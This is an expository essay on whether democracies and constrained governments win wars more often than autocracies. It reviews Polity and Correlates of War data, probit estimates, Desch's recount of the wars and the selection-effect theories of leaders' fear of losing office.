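# Whether Constrained Democracies Outperform Autocracies in War and Strategic Rivalry

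## Terms, data and the history of the question

Whether democracies do better in war than autocracies is an old question. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have tried to settle it by taking a list of wars, assigning each side a rating for how democratic its government was, and checking who won. In most of these studies, the more democratic side wins more often. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, attribute the advantage to leaders' need for the consent of the people they govern. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, replies that a close look at the cases shows regime type hardly matters.

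The dispute also covers rivalry without fighting. States compete over weapons, allies and technologies such as AI, and here too some leaders can act alone while others need agreement first.

### Opinion before 1990

For most of Western history, the prevailing view was that democracies were bad at war. The classic text for this view is Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War, which democratic Athens lost to authoritarian Sparta. The low point came in Sicily, where the Athenian assembly voted to send a great fleet in 415 BC and Athens had lost the whole force two years later. Herodotus had taken the opposite view. He wrote that the Athenians were no better at war than their neighbours while tyrants ruled them, but became "best of all by a long shot" once the tyrants were gone.

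The drafters of the United States Constitution in 1787 worried more about kings than about crowds. *Chaining the Dog of War* (Ginsburg 2014) recounts their debate over war powers. When an early plan seemed to give the power of war to the national executive, Charles Pinckney objected that this would make the office monarchical, and James Wilson argued that the power was legislative by nature. A committee then gave Congress the power to "make" war. Pinckney wanted the Senate alone to hold this power because it would act faster. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed replacing "make" with "declare", which left the president free to repel a sudden attack. Roger Sherman said the executive should be able "to repel and not to commence war". The framers knew that Congress would slow decisions about war, and they considered this a benefit except in true emergencies.

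Later observers were more pessimistic. Alexis de Tocqueville judged democratic governments "decidedly inferior" in conducting foreign affairs. After the Union's defeat at Bull Run, General William Tecumseh Sherman doubted that a democracy could produce the discipline "without which an army is but a mob". Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, recalls the fear in the 1930s that the Western democracies could not stand up to Nazi Germany, and the Cold War fear that the United States would fall short against the Soviet Union as Athens had against Sparta. John F. Kennedy shared the second fear, saying that a democracy competing with a system built primarily for war was "at a disadvantage".

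These people were discussing different things. Thucydides described an assembly voting on strategy, the framers feared one man deciding alone, and General Sherman complained about soldiers.

### Elections, limits and public debate

The word "democracy" covers at least three arrangements. Elections let citizens remove a leader. Limits on the executive require a leader to get agreement from someone else, usually a legislature or court, before acting. Free public debate lets people outside the government learn what it is doing and argue that it is wrong. Most established democracies have all three, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another.

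An elected leader can still face few limits on his power. Charles de Gaulle was an elected president, but he worked within only slight to moderate limits, according to the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, the guide to the ratings that most studies of war use. The project's coders therefore rated the early Fifth Republic as less democratic than the United States or West Germany. They raised France's rating in the 1980s, when President François Mitterrand, who was also elected, had less room to act because he had to govern alongside a hostile parliamentary majority.

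Soviet voters could not remove Nikita Khrushchev, but his colleagues in the Communist Party leadership did in October 1964. The Polity IV Project covers such cases by counting limits imposed on a ruler by any "accountability group", such as a ruling party, a council of nobles, or the army in a country prone to coups. It classifies a ruler as having no limits if he appoints most of the group's members and can dismiss them at will.

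A constrained government is one whose leader needs the consent of other bodies to act. An accountable leader is one whom some domestic group can remove or punish for failure. Constraint works before a decision and accountability mostly after it, though the two overlap in practice. Reiter and Stam describe voters who punish past failures, voters who pick whoever looks best for the future, and institutions that make a leader win consent at the moment of choice. They put most weight on the last of these, which is close to a constraint on the executive.

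A third term, veto player, comes from Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and means a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some veto players hold a constitutional office or control a legislative chamber, and others are parties in a governing coalition. Two chambers controlled by the same party will rarely block each other, so the index of political constraints documented in Henisz's *Codebook 2005* combines the number of independent veto points with the preferences of the people who occupy them.

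Written constitutions do not reliably show how constrained a government is in going to war. Ginsburg compared the war powers in constitutions in force since 1950 and found that the legislature had a right to approve war in 34 percent of presidential democracies, 31 percent of military dictatorships and only 18 percent of parliamentary democracies. Most of the parliamentary democracies' constitutions had no provision on declaring war, perhaps because their drafters took parliament's authority for granted.

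### The Polity score

Nearly every statistical study of democracy and victory measures regimes with the Polity score, which runs from -10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). The Polity Project's *About Polity* suggests calling states at +6 or above democracies, those at -6 or below autocracies, and those in between "anocracies", or mixed regimes. The ratings cover 1800 to 2018.

Coders build the score from two scales of 0 to 10, one for democratic features and one for autocratic features, and subtract the second from the first. Grouping the Polity IV Project's weights by subject shows what goes into it:

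| What the coders judge | Most it can add | Most it can take off |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive gains office | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on the chief executive | 4 | 3 |
| How open and organised political competition is | 3 | 4 |

Coders first rate the limits on each state's executive on a scale of 1 to 7. At 1, the ruler may govern by decree or dismiss the assembly at will. At 3, the legislature can block some of the executive's acts. At 5, a legislature or party council often defeats the leader's proposals and sometimes refuses funds. At 7, other bodies have at least as much authority as the executive, as when parliament chooses the prime minister and can remove him. Moving from 1 to 7 shifts the Polity score by seven of a possible twenty points.

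The combined score makes it hard to separate the effects of elections from those of limits on the leader. A country with open elections and full political competition whose leader is at 3 on the limits scale scores 3 + 3 - 1 = 5, one point short of a democracy. A one-party state that represses all opposition but whose party council often overrules the leader scores -4, while an otherwise identical state whose ruler faces no limits scores -9. A study that only divides states at +6 puts all three in the same category. Using the whole scale distinguishes them but does not show which components produced a given score.

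Researchers can use the limits scale on its own, but it is less reliable than the overall score. When the project compared new ratings for 148 countries with the previous round, the overall scores for 131 countries were within two points of each other, and limits on the executive were by far the most common source of disagreement. Executive power shifts with circumstances from year to year, so coders find it hard to rate at any one moment.

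The larger gap in the Polity data is the lack of a direct measure of free debate. The Polity IV Project lists civil liberties as one of the three essential elements of democracy but states that it has no coded data on them. Its measure of political competition is at best a proxy, so a correlation between Polity scores and victory is weak evidence about the value of a free press. Researchers can instead use the Varieties of Democracy data (V-Dem 2018), which include separate indices for clean elections, freedom of expression, and judicial and legislative constraints on the executive.

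### The list of wars

The data on wars come from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer and Melvin Small began. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths across all participants in a twelve-month period. These deaths include soldiers who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians. An interstate war must also have a recognised state on each side. A state qualifies as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops to combat or loses 100.

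Under these rules, a conflict can change category partway through. Vietnam counts as a civil war from 1960 and becomes an interstate war only in February 1965, when the United States began bombing the North. The 2003 invasion of Iraq counts as an interstate war from 19 March to 2 May, but the later fight against the Iraqi resistance is on a separate list of wars between a state and a non-state force abroad. Win rates based only on the interstate list therefore exclude that later fight.

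The initiator is the state whose forces made the first attack in strength, according to the consensus of historians. Singer and Small attached no blame to the label, since a state can provoke a war without starting it. If one army occupies undefended ground and the other side fires first, either could be the initiator, and Singer and Small reasoned differently about the Mexican-American War and the Sino-Indian War. The target is the state under attack, but the data have no separate code for it. *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees 2023) records only "yes" or "no" for whether a state initiated the war, so an ally that joins later gets the same "no" as the country that was invaded.

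The project also follows the specialists' consensus in coding outcomes. It counts every participant on the winning side as a winner, whatever it contributed. Poland and Belgium are coded as winners of the Second World War although Germany overran both, and Italy appears twice, as a loser until 1943 and as a winner after changing sides. The current codes also allow for compromises and stalemates. Many studies drop these draws, but Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the link between democracy and victory loses statistical significance when the analysis includes them.

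Winning here means doing better on military aims by the end of the fighting. Reiter defends this standard over judging a war by its long-run benefits, which are harder to settle. The Iraq War looked like a gain for the United States in December 2003 and a disaster by 2005, and people still argue over whether the Six-Day War of 1967 was good for Israel. The defence is reasonable, but under this standard a high win rate doesn't prove good strategy.

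The list also contains clear errors. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked its 95 interstate wars against the project's own rules and found reasons to revise the participants, the initiator, the outcome or the existence of the war in more than 30 percent of them. The documentation for *cow_war_inter*, an R version of the data, warns of ten cases with battle-death totals of exactly 1,000 or 1,001, suspiciously close to the threshold. Because there are so few wars, a handful of changes can alter a result.

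### What a probit model estimates

Once each state in each war has a Polity score and a result, a researcher needs a way to relate the two. The outcome is a win or a loss, so a straight line will not do: extended far enough, it would predict chances below zero or above 100 percent. A probit model avoids this by adding up the factors into a single number and converting that number into a probability with the bell curve:

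P(win) = Φ(a + b × Polity score)

Here Φ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the number in brackets. The numbers a and b are the values that best fit the recorded wins and losses.

Desch estimated this simplest version using Reiter and Stam's data on 197 cases, each covering one state's part in a war or a phase of a war. He found a constant a of 0.141 and a slope b of 0.036. For a state at -10, the sum is about -0.22, which converts to a 41 percent chance of winning. The chance rises to 56 percent for a state at 0 and 69 percent for a state at +10. The slope is about 2.6 times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, so chance alone would rarely produce one this large. But the Polity score alone is a weak predictor of who wins a particular war.

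Researchers then add terms for military capabilities, allies, terrain and strategy so that the model compares states in similar positions. They estimate separate slopes for initiators and targets to see whether democracy helps only the states that choose their wars. A probit cannot adjust for factors that nobody has measured. It also treats the cases as independent, although Desch points out that the 197 cases come from only 66 countries.

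### The proposed causes

Most explanations of the correlation give democracy some credit for the victories. The last one here gives it none.

- Leaders who expect to lose office after a defeat start only the wars they think they will win, which raises their win rate even if their armies fight no better (a selection effect).
- Open debate, and officers who can bring bad news without risking their careers, give leaders a truer picture of their chances.
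- A legislature whose consent the leader needs slows the decision down and weeds out some bad wars, at a cost in speed when speed counts.
- Enemies, allies and lenders have more reason to believe a leader who had to win agreement at home before making a threat or a promise.
- People who have consented to a war pay for it and serve in it more willingly, and soldiers from free societies show more initiative in battle.
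- Wealth, education, secure borders and strong allies make a country more likely to be democratic and also more likely to win, so the regime itself may add nothing.

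## How often democracies win, and how the wars are counted

Reiter and Stam calculate that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. Desch, their best-known critic, got a similar figure when he repeated the count. The two sides disagree about which wars to count and whether democratic government affected the outcomes.

### The raw record

The modern debate starts with Lake's *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), which examined the wars since 1815 in which at least one state was a democracy on the Polity scale. Desch followed the same method with newer data and found 31 such wars. Three were draws: Korea, the War of Attrition between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, and the Lebanon war of 1982. Democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82 percent. If each war were a coin toss, a record at least that good would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

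Reiter and Stam also included wars in which neither side was a democracy, and asked whether the more democratic side won. Desch's version of this count has 75 wars. He excluded 24 because the democracy scores were missing or equal, or because the war was a draw or still going on. The more democratic side won 36 of the remaining 51, or 71 percent.

The wider count includes more wars, but the "more democratic" side in a war may not be very democratic. Imperial Japan was the more democratic side when it beat China in 1895 and when it seized Manchuria in 1931–33, so both wars count in democracy's favour.

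Military strength predicts the winner about as well as democracy does. In interstate wars between 1800 and 1998, the stronger side won nearly 71 percent of the time, according to a count by Ivan Arreguín-Toft that Desch cites. So the raw record doesn't show whether democracies win because they are democratic or because they are strong.

### Initiators and targets

Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, used who started the war to tell rival explanations apart. If democracies fight better, because they have more resources or more public support, they should win more often whether they attack or are attacked. If their leaders are just careful about which wars to start, the advantage should show up only among initiators, since a target does not choose its war.

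They tested this on interstate wars from 1816 to 1982 with a probit model, and their 2002 book extends the work. Desch re-ran one of the book's models on its 197 cases and published the coefficients. The model controls for military strength, terrain and strategy. Its slope on the Polity score is 0.068 for initiators and 0.064 for targets, each a little over twice its standard error.

With those slopes, a state that has an even chance of winning at Polity 0 would, with other circumstances unchanged, have a 75 percent chance at +10 if it started the war and a 74 percent chance if it was the target. Starting the war helps any kind of regime. For a state at Polity 0, the model's separate term for initiation raises an even chance to 82 percent.

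The near-identical slopes suggest that democracies' careful choice of wars doesn't explain their whole advantage, because they also do better in wars that other states chose. The choice of wars could still explain it if autocrats start wars carelessly, since the democracies they attack would then win more often than other targets, even if democratic armies were no better than anyone else's.

Reed and Clark (2000), in *War Initiators and War Winners*, describe a related problem. A probit on war outcomes uses only the wars that happened. If democratic leaders turn down bad wars because of things no dataset records, such as intelligence about the enemy's morale, then the wars they do fight are winnable for reasons missing from the model. The effect of that selection is then mistaken for an effect of how democracies fight. In their simulations, this could make estimates of democracies' fighting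 ability too high.

Desch used the same model to calculate how much the chance of winning changes with a one-unit change in each variable. The result was 0.027 for democracy among initiators, 1.48 for a state's own capabilities and 1.87 for its allies' capabilities. He concluded that democracy has one of the smallest effects of any variable.

That comparison is misleading because the units differ so much. One unit of democracy is one point on the Polity scale, which has a range of twenty. Capabilities are measured as a share between 0 and 1, so one unit takes a state from having none of the strength in the war to having all of it. On Desch's own figures, ten more Polity points raise an otherwise average initiator's chance of winning by about 27 percentage points, and an extra tenth of the capabilities raises it by about 15. Capabilities still matter more over their full range, but the effect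 of democracy in this model is substantial.

### Desch's recount

The larger part of Desch's case concerns the wars themselves. He argued that most of them cannot test whether regime type matters, because something else obviously settled the result. He removed wars of these kinds:

- wars won by a "mixed alliance", in which the democracy had less than half of the winning side's strength on at least two of three measures (iron and steel production, troops and population);
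- "gross mismatches", in which one side had more than a 2:1 advantage on at least two of those measures;
- wars that were really several separate wars under one name;
- wars in which one side had far more at stake than the other.

The standard list, for example, counts the Second World War as one war, which the democracies won. Desch splits it into three. In one of these, fought in May and June 1940, Germany beat Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands with about 0.8 times their iron and steel production, 0.9 times their troops and 0.8 times their population. He counts this as a fair fight that the democracies lost.

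The Soviet Union did most of the fighting in the European war after June 1941. Germany kept roughly 85 percent of its army on the eastern front for most of that war and took about 75 percent of its casualties there. The Allies also had 3.8 times the Axis's iron and steel production and about 2.5 times its population. In the Pacific, the two sides had about the same number of troops, but the Allies had 13 times Japan's iron and steel production and ten times its population. Splitting World War II in this way replaces one democratic victory with one democratic defeat and two wars that are left out of the count.

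Applied to the whole list, these rules remove most of the evidence:

| Wars included | All wars with a winner | Desch's fair tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side a democracy | Democracies won 23 of 28 (82%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| One side more democratic than the other | More democratic side won 36 of 51 (71%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The three defeats among the nine are the First World War up to 1917, the Battle of France and the Sino-Indian War of 1962. Israel won half of the six victories, in its wars of 1948, 1967 and 1973. The other three are the Russo-Polish War of 1919–20, the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras, and the Falklands War.

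With so few wars in the count, classifying one differently can shift the win rate. Desch lists a Central American war of 1885 as a win for the more democratic side in a footnote but as a loss in his appendix. His total of 12 wins out of 21 uses the appendix's classification. Using the footnote's would make it 13.

Nine wars are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If democracies had an even chance of winning each war, they would win six or more out of nine about a quarter of the time, so the record could be luck. But they would also win six or fewer about one time in five if their true rate were 82 percent.

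In 2003, Desch and his critics argued over the recount. Reiter and Stam objected that cutting so many cases skewed the results. Lake objected that the design was not a fair test of democracy's link with success in war. His objection fits his earlier argument that democracies put more resources into security and tend to form overwhelming coalitions against expansionist autocracies. If he is right, democracy produces victory through large alliances and lopsided wars, and Desch excluded the evidence for this.

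Desch said he would count the mismatched wars if his opponents could prove that regime type had caused the mismatches. He also pointed out that Reiter and Stam reject the idea that democracies win through superior resources, so they should welcome evenly matched wars as test cases.

Evenly matched wars are a good test of whether democratic soldiers fight better, but a poor test of whether democratic leaders choose their wars well. A leader who chooses well will often choose a weak opponent, so the better a democracy's leaders choose, the more of its victories Desch's rules exclude.

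### What 34 cases can show

Desch also re-estimated the simple probit after changing the codings he disagreed with and keeping only the fair fights, which cut the sample from 197 cases to 34. The effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant.

| | All cases | Fair fights only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 197 | 34 |
| Constant | 0.141 | -0.344 |
| Slope on Polity score | 0.0359 | 0.0364 |
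| Standard error of the slope | 0.0137 | 0.0313 |
| Chance of winning at -10 | 41% | 24% |
| Chance of winning at +10 | 69% | 51% |

The percentages in the right-hand column come from the same formula as before. At +10 the sum is -0.344 + 0.364 = 0.020, which converts to 51 percent. At -10 it is -0.344 - 0.364 = -0.708, which converts to 24 percent. The lower constant means that states of every kind win less often in this sample, but the gap between the most and least democratic states is 27 percentage points, close to the 28 points in the full data.

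The slope hardly changed, but the standard error rose by a factor of 2.3. Cutting the sample from 197 cases to 34 should raise it by a factor of about 2.4, because standard errors grow roughly with the square root of the factor by which the sample shrinks. The result would have lost statistical significance in much the same way if Desch had deleted cases at random and the slope had stayed the same.

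The 95 percent confidence interval for the new slope runs from about -0.025 to 0.098, which includes both zero and an effect nearly three times the size of the original. If the true slope were the one in the full data, 34 cases with this much noise would give a significant result only about one time in five. The loss of significance is therefore weak evidence that regime type has no effect. Desch does show that the fair fights alone cannot establish the advantage, which is a gap in his opponents' case.

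He adds that he ran the larger model, with all its controls, on the fair fights and found no sign that democracies select their wars better. That test is even weaker because the model has to estimate thirteen coefficients.

### Draws and disputed victories

Downes instead put draws back in. Dropping them simplifies the outcome to a win or a loss, but it overstates the success of any state that often fights to a standstill. With draws included, among them the American war in Vietnam, he found no statistically significant advantage for democracies, either as initiators or as targets. This result is harder to dismiss than the loss of significance in the fair-fight sample, because a larger sample should make a real effect easier to detect.

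The effect of the draws depends on the dataset. Counting the three excluded draws as failures to win lowers democracies' success rate from 82 percent to 74 percent, which is still high.

Historians disagree about who won some of the wars. Reiter and Stam treat the War of Attrition and the 1982 Lebanon war as Israeli victories. Desch replies that most analysts, including the people who compiled the original data, regard both as draws. He quotes the Israeli politician and former general Ezer Weizman, who said it was "no more than foolishness" to claim that Israel had won the War of Attrition.

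Desch also objects that their data count two Israeli victories in 1973, one over Egypt and one over Syria, and separate British and American victories over Germany. He concedes that splitting up wars adds autocratic victories too, since the same data count Germany's defeats of Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and France as four.

Desch does not count the Sinai War of 1956 as a victory for Israel, which won the fighting but then had to give back the territory under American pressure. Reiter answers that anyone who judges wars by their lasting benefits has to do so for autocracies too. Germany's victories over Belgium and Russia in the First World War and over Poland and France in the Second would then become defeats, as would Iraq's victory over Kuwait in 1990. Reiter is right that democracies and autocracies have to be judged by the same standard, but nobody can say which way the totals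 would move until someone has recoded the whole list.

### Three countries with most of the wins

Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the cases with a Polity score of 9 or 10 in Reiter and Stam's data. Desch found that they account for 75 percent of the victories by such states.

This matters because the probit treats its cases as independent. If Israel beats its neighbours four times for reasons peculiar to those countries, the wars enter the model as four observations but provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence. Britain is an island, the United States has an ocean on either side, and both, like Israel, are near the top of the Polity scale. Anything else the three share, or anything particular to one of them, will look like an effect of democracy unless the model controls for it.

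Statisticians have partial remedies. Robust standard errors estimate the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't correct for a missing cause. A researcher can also compare each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the country. That works only if the country's regime has changed, which limits its use for the United States and Israel, since both were founded on democratic principles. Desch would prefer better data on the missing causes and, where such data are unavailable, recommends studying the individual wars closely.

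### Common causes of democracy and victory

Such a missing cause could explain the whole correlation. Desch took his candidate causes, such as wealth and secure geography, from the many conditions that political scientists think help democracy become established.

If these conditions also produce the victories, a country that has them should have won its wars before it became democratic as well as after. Desch tested this on Britain and France, which both have long predemocratic histories. Each country won a similar share of its wars since 1648 as in the modern list, which begins in 1816. Britain won 35 of about 43 wars since 1648 (81 percent) and 8 of 9 in the modern list. France won 18 of 31 (58 percent) and 9 of 16.

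Two countries are too few for a strong test, and the British figures can be interpreted another way. After 1688 the British crown depended on Parliament for money, more than a century before most men could vote. For most of the period, Britain had limits on its executive without mass elections. Its long run of victories is evidence that mass elections were unnecessary for success in war, but much weaker evidence against the value of constrained government.

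Gibler and Miller (2013), in *Quick Victories?*, propose territorial threat as a common cause that links democracy to victory. A country that no longer fears losing land to a neighbour is more likely to become and stay democratic. It also has fewer of the disputes that are hardest to walk away from, so it can choose its fights more freely. A study that doesn't measure territorial threat may therefore credit democracy with the benefits of settled borders. Henderson and Bayer (2013), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, treat wealth and military capability as alternatives to democracy in explaining who wins.

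Whether the model should include wealth or capability depends on what causes what. Lake holds that democracies devote more resources to security because their societies prevent rulers from extracting excess income for themselves. If so, democracy helps partly by increasing military strength, and a model that holds strength constant will miss that part of its effect. Desch thinks research on development gives more support to the opposite view, that wealth helps create democracies. In that case, leaving wealth out overstates democracy's effect.

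Reiter and Stam conclude that wealth is not the reason democracies win, and the democratic advantage in their data persists when military capabilities are held constant. Raw strength is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Secure geography and settled borders remain possible explanations, since the model that Desch re-ran controls for neither.

Desch also suggests that whether a regime is settled may help explain who wins. The average winner in Reiter and Stam's data has a Polity score of -1.41. This doesn't refute their case, because many of the wars had no democracy in them and somebody usually won. Strong democracies and strong autocracies both tend to win, while the mixed regimes in between tend to lose. Mixed regimes also don't last as long as the other two. They may lose because they are in the middle of political change, in which case a settled autocracy would have much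 of the same advantage as a settled democracy.

### Parliaments and presidents, 1919–2020

A recent count shows the same weakness in the middle of the scale. Lytvyn and Demchenko (2026), in *Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War*, cover 59 wars from 1919 to 2020. They include much smaller wars than the standard list does. A war qualifies if each main participant lost at least 50 soldiers or deployed at least 600. They count at most seven states per war, which gives 153 cases of a state taking part, 138 of them with Polity ratings.

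Unlike most of the earlier studies, they keep the draws and sort governments both by Polity score and by whether parliament or the head of state has more control over forming and dismissing the government.

| Type of government | Won | Drew | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 27 | 7 | 6 | 68% |
| Mixed regime | 8 | 9 | 19 | 22% |
| Autocracy | 20 | 17 | 25 | 32% |
| Parliament dominant | 31 | 14 | 14 | 53% |
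| Head of state dominant | 15 | 9 | 18 | 36% |
| Balanced | 5 | 3 | 4 | 42% |
| Atypical | 10 | 11 | 19 | 25% |

Democracies won about twice as often as autocracies even when draws are included in the total. Without draws, democracies' success rate is 82 percent, the same as in the count of wars since 1815, although the two counts cover overlapping periods and many of the same wars. On these figures, draws alone do not explain the democratic advantage. However, these are raw figures, whereas Downes's finding concerns statistical models.

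The comparison of parliaments and presidents is newer and bears more directly on limits to executive power. States with dominant parliaments won 53 percent of the time, against 36 percent for states with dominant heads of state. Much of the parliamentary advantage comes from a handful of monarchies. Parliamentary monarchies, which include Britain, won 11 of their 14 wars, and half of their cases are in Europe, where they won every time. Parliamentary republics won 20 of 46 (43 percent), not far above the 8 of 23 (35 percent) for presidential republics.

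The result also depends on how researchers treat atypical systems, such as one-party states that have a parliament on paper. Lytvyn and Demchenko report a correlation of 0.19 between parliamentary control and war outcomes when they leave these systems out, and 0.16 when they assign each one to the nearest standard type. The correlation between the Polity score and war outcomes is 0.23, which is also modest.

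Lytvyn and Demchenko combine their results for regimes and for systems of government to conclude that parliamentary democracies are the most likely to win. Isolating the effect of a parliament would require comparing parliamentary democracies with presidential ones, but the sample contains few presidential democracies. Lytvyn and Demchenko report that most of the presidential and semi-presidential states in it were autocracies or mixed regimes. The United States is the only presidential republic with a consistent record of victory, and France under the Fifth Republic is the exception among semi-presidential states. Comparing parliamentary with presidential systems therefore largely amounts to comparing democracies with other regimes.

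A dominant parliament does not always constrain a leader either. A prime minister whose party has a disciplined majority may get consent for a war more easily than a president who faces a hostile legislature. Parliament's power to dismiss the government makes the prime minister accountable, but its members may not use that power to stop him.

Lytvyn and Demchenko deliberately left out wealth, military spending and alliances, and they report correlations without claiming causation. The omitted factors may therefore explain some of their results. For example, absolute monarchies, whose rulers face the fewest limits, won three of their four wars, a better rate than parliamentary republics. Lytvyn and Demchenko attribute these victories largely to partnerships with democracies.

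## How fear of losing office affects which wars leaders start

Reiter and Stam explain democratic victories mainly by a selection effect, in which leaders who fear losing office after a defeat start only wars they are confident of winning. They expect elected leaders to fear losing office more than autocrats do, because autocrats can often survive a defeat by repressing their opponents and so accept worse odds.

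In *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues 2011), Reiter defends the theory against Desch and Downes, and the three argue over five wars in detail. Much of their disagreement is about how likely a defeated leader is to lose office and how much he has to fear if he does, neither of which the Polity score measures.

### The choice as a calculation

Suppose a leader gains G from winning a war and pays C for fighting it, whatever the result. If he loses the war, he has a chance q of losing office, which would cost him O. With a chance p of winning, the war is worth pG - (1 - p)qO - C to him. If peace is worth zero, he fights when

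p > (C + qO) / (G + qO)

The table uses invented values to show how this works, with C = 1 and G = 10 throughout. The last two columns assume that the leader has 100 opportunities for war, whose odds of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

| Leader | q | O | Lowest odds he accepts | Wars started | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.8 | 20 | 65% | 35 | 83% |
| Autocrat who can retire safely | 0.2 | 20 | 36% | 64 | 68% |
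| Autocrat who risks death | 0.2 | 80 | 65% | 35 | 83% |

The democrat starts only wars with odds of winning between 65 and 100 percent, which average about 83 percent. The first autocrat also starts wars with odds as low as 36 percent, which lowers his average to 68 percent. Neither is better at fighting. But the democrat wins fewer wars in total, about 29 to the first autocrat's 44, because he turns down many that he would probably have won.

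The last row illustrates the main objection to the theory. This autocrat is only a quarter as likely as the democrat to lose office after a defeat, but he has four times as much to lose. The formula depends on q and O only through their product, so he is exactly as cautious as the democrat. The theory therefore predicts that democrats choose better wars only if their whole expected penalty is larger, not just their chance of removal.

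### Private rewards and public victories

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues generalized the argument in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their theory distinguishes the selectorate, which is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition is around half of the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a small circle of officers and officials.

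A leader can keep his coalition loyal with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as national security, which benefit everyone. Private goods become less effective as the coalition grows. A ruler with $1 billion to hand out can give $1 million to each of 1,000 supporters, but only $100 to each of 10 million. The leader of a large coalition therefore depends more on policies that work, including success in war.

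The same arithmetic applies to how hard a leader tries to win once a war has begun. In a simple version of the model, he spends his spare resources on winning if victory is worth more to each member of his coalition than that member's share of those resources. In the example, victory would have to be worth more than $1 million to each member of the small coalition, but only more than $100 to each member of the large one. The model therefore predicts that democracies will be choosier about entering wars and also try harder to win them.

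The size of the selectorate affects how loyal a ruler's supporters are. If a ruler needs few supporters and can draw them from a large population, each supporter knows that he is easy to replace and has little chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition, so he will tend to stand by the ruler even after a defeat. Stalin's subordinates were in this position because the Communist Party had opened senior posts to people of any background.

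Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues tested the model on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions were less willing than other leaders to go to war when the odds were not overwhelmingly in their favour. They were also selective about disputes short of war, but less so, as one would expect if losing a dispute does less political damage than losing a war. Leaders with small coalitions showed no such caution in either case. These findings are better evidence for the selection effect than a win rate because they concern which conflicts leaders entered at given odds, but they do not show that fear of removal was the reason.

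### What happens to leaders who lose

Reiter cites Hein Goemans's work on how leaders lose office as evidence that that fear is justified. In 2008 Goemans reported that elected leaders who lose wars are significantly more likely to be removed by irregular means, such as a coup. These removals are more likely to end in death, prison or exile.

Downes thinks this finding weakens the theory. Reiter and Stam's argument concerns voters and lawful procedures, and Goemans found that defeat did not make removal by regular means more likely. In an earlier study, Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that neither victory nor defeat systematically affected whether democratic leaders lost office. Desch adds that Goemans himself said his results cast doubt on a straightforward application of the selection argument to war.

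In the formula, q is how much defeat raises the leader's chance of losing office, whether voters or colonels remove him. A prime minister who will probably lose the next election anyway risks little more by losing a war. If defeat adds nothing to his risk, q is zero, and in the example he will accept odds as low as 10 percent.

These null results may understate how much leaders fear losing office, because researchers can see how defeat affects only the leaders who went to war. If leaders who expect punishment avoid risky wars, those who fight and lose will tend to be the ones who expected to stay in office after a defeat. Their survival is weak evidence of what would have happened to the leaders who held back. The electoral part of the theory could still be true, but the records of leaders' fates give it little direct support.

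In 2010 Alexandre Debs and Goemans offered a different explanation for why democracies avoid war. They argued that a democratic leader's time in office depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and that democratic leaders fare relatively well after leaving office. Such leaders can make concessions to an enemy with less personal risk, but a ruler who might lose his life along with his job may find it safer to fight than to accept an unpopular settlement.

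The basic formula leaves out this possibility because it sets the value of peace at zero. If staying out of a war would cost the leader D at home, he fights when

p > (C + qO - D) / (G + qO)

With D = 10, the democrat in the table will accept odds as low as 27 percent, down from 65 percent. So fear of losing office can also push a leader into a bad war if his public or his allies in government would punish him for avoiding it.

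In the Middle East, some leaders have survived defeat, while others have lost office despite winning. Gamal Abdel Nasser remained in power in Egypt after losing to Israel in 1956 and 1967. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Hafez al-Assad of Syria stayed in power after the 1973 war. Israel won that war, yet its prime minister, Golda Meir, and its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, resigned over their mistakes in it. Israeli leaders were more accountable than their enemies, but they had to answer for how they ran the war as well as for its result.

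### Autocrats who answer to someone

Jessica Weeks argues that many autocrats also have reason to fear failure. Senior members of a ruling party or an army often hold power because of their rank or ability and would keep it if the leader fell, so they can risk removing him. This contradicts the selectorate model's assumption that members of a small coalition stand to lose everything along with their leader.

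Weeks distinguishes autocracies by who can punish the leader. She finds that regimes where civilian party officials can do so are no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts, but that military juntas and personalist regimes start more conflicts than these civilian regimes. Junta leaders also answer to an inner circle, but its members are officers, who tend to be less sceptical of using force. Personalist rulers have no such group to restrain them, and the people who reach that position are often unusually willing to use violence.

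If she is right, even unelected leaders will be cautious about war when some group can remove them and has reason to dislike a damaging failure. The Soviet Union was a one-party state under both Stalin and Khrushchev, but only Khrushchev had colleagues who could dismiss him. A study that compares democracies with all autocracies will average these two kinds of autocracy together.

*War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) argues that voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from legislators, senior officials and military leaders. An elected leader who keeps these elites on his side can usually manage public opinion. There are few enough of them that he can bargain with each one, but some can block his other plans if he refuses their demands. Much of the accountability in a democracy may therefore come from a small group, as it does in a party-run autocracy, although elites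 in a democracy can also alert the voters.

### Punishment or consent

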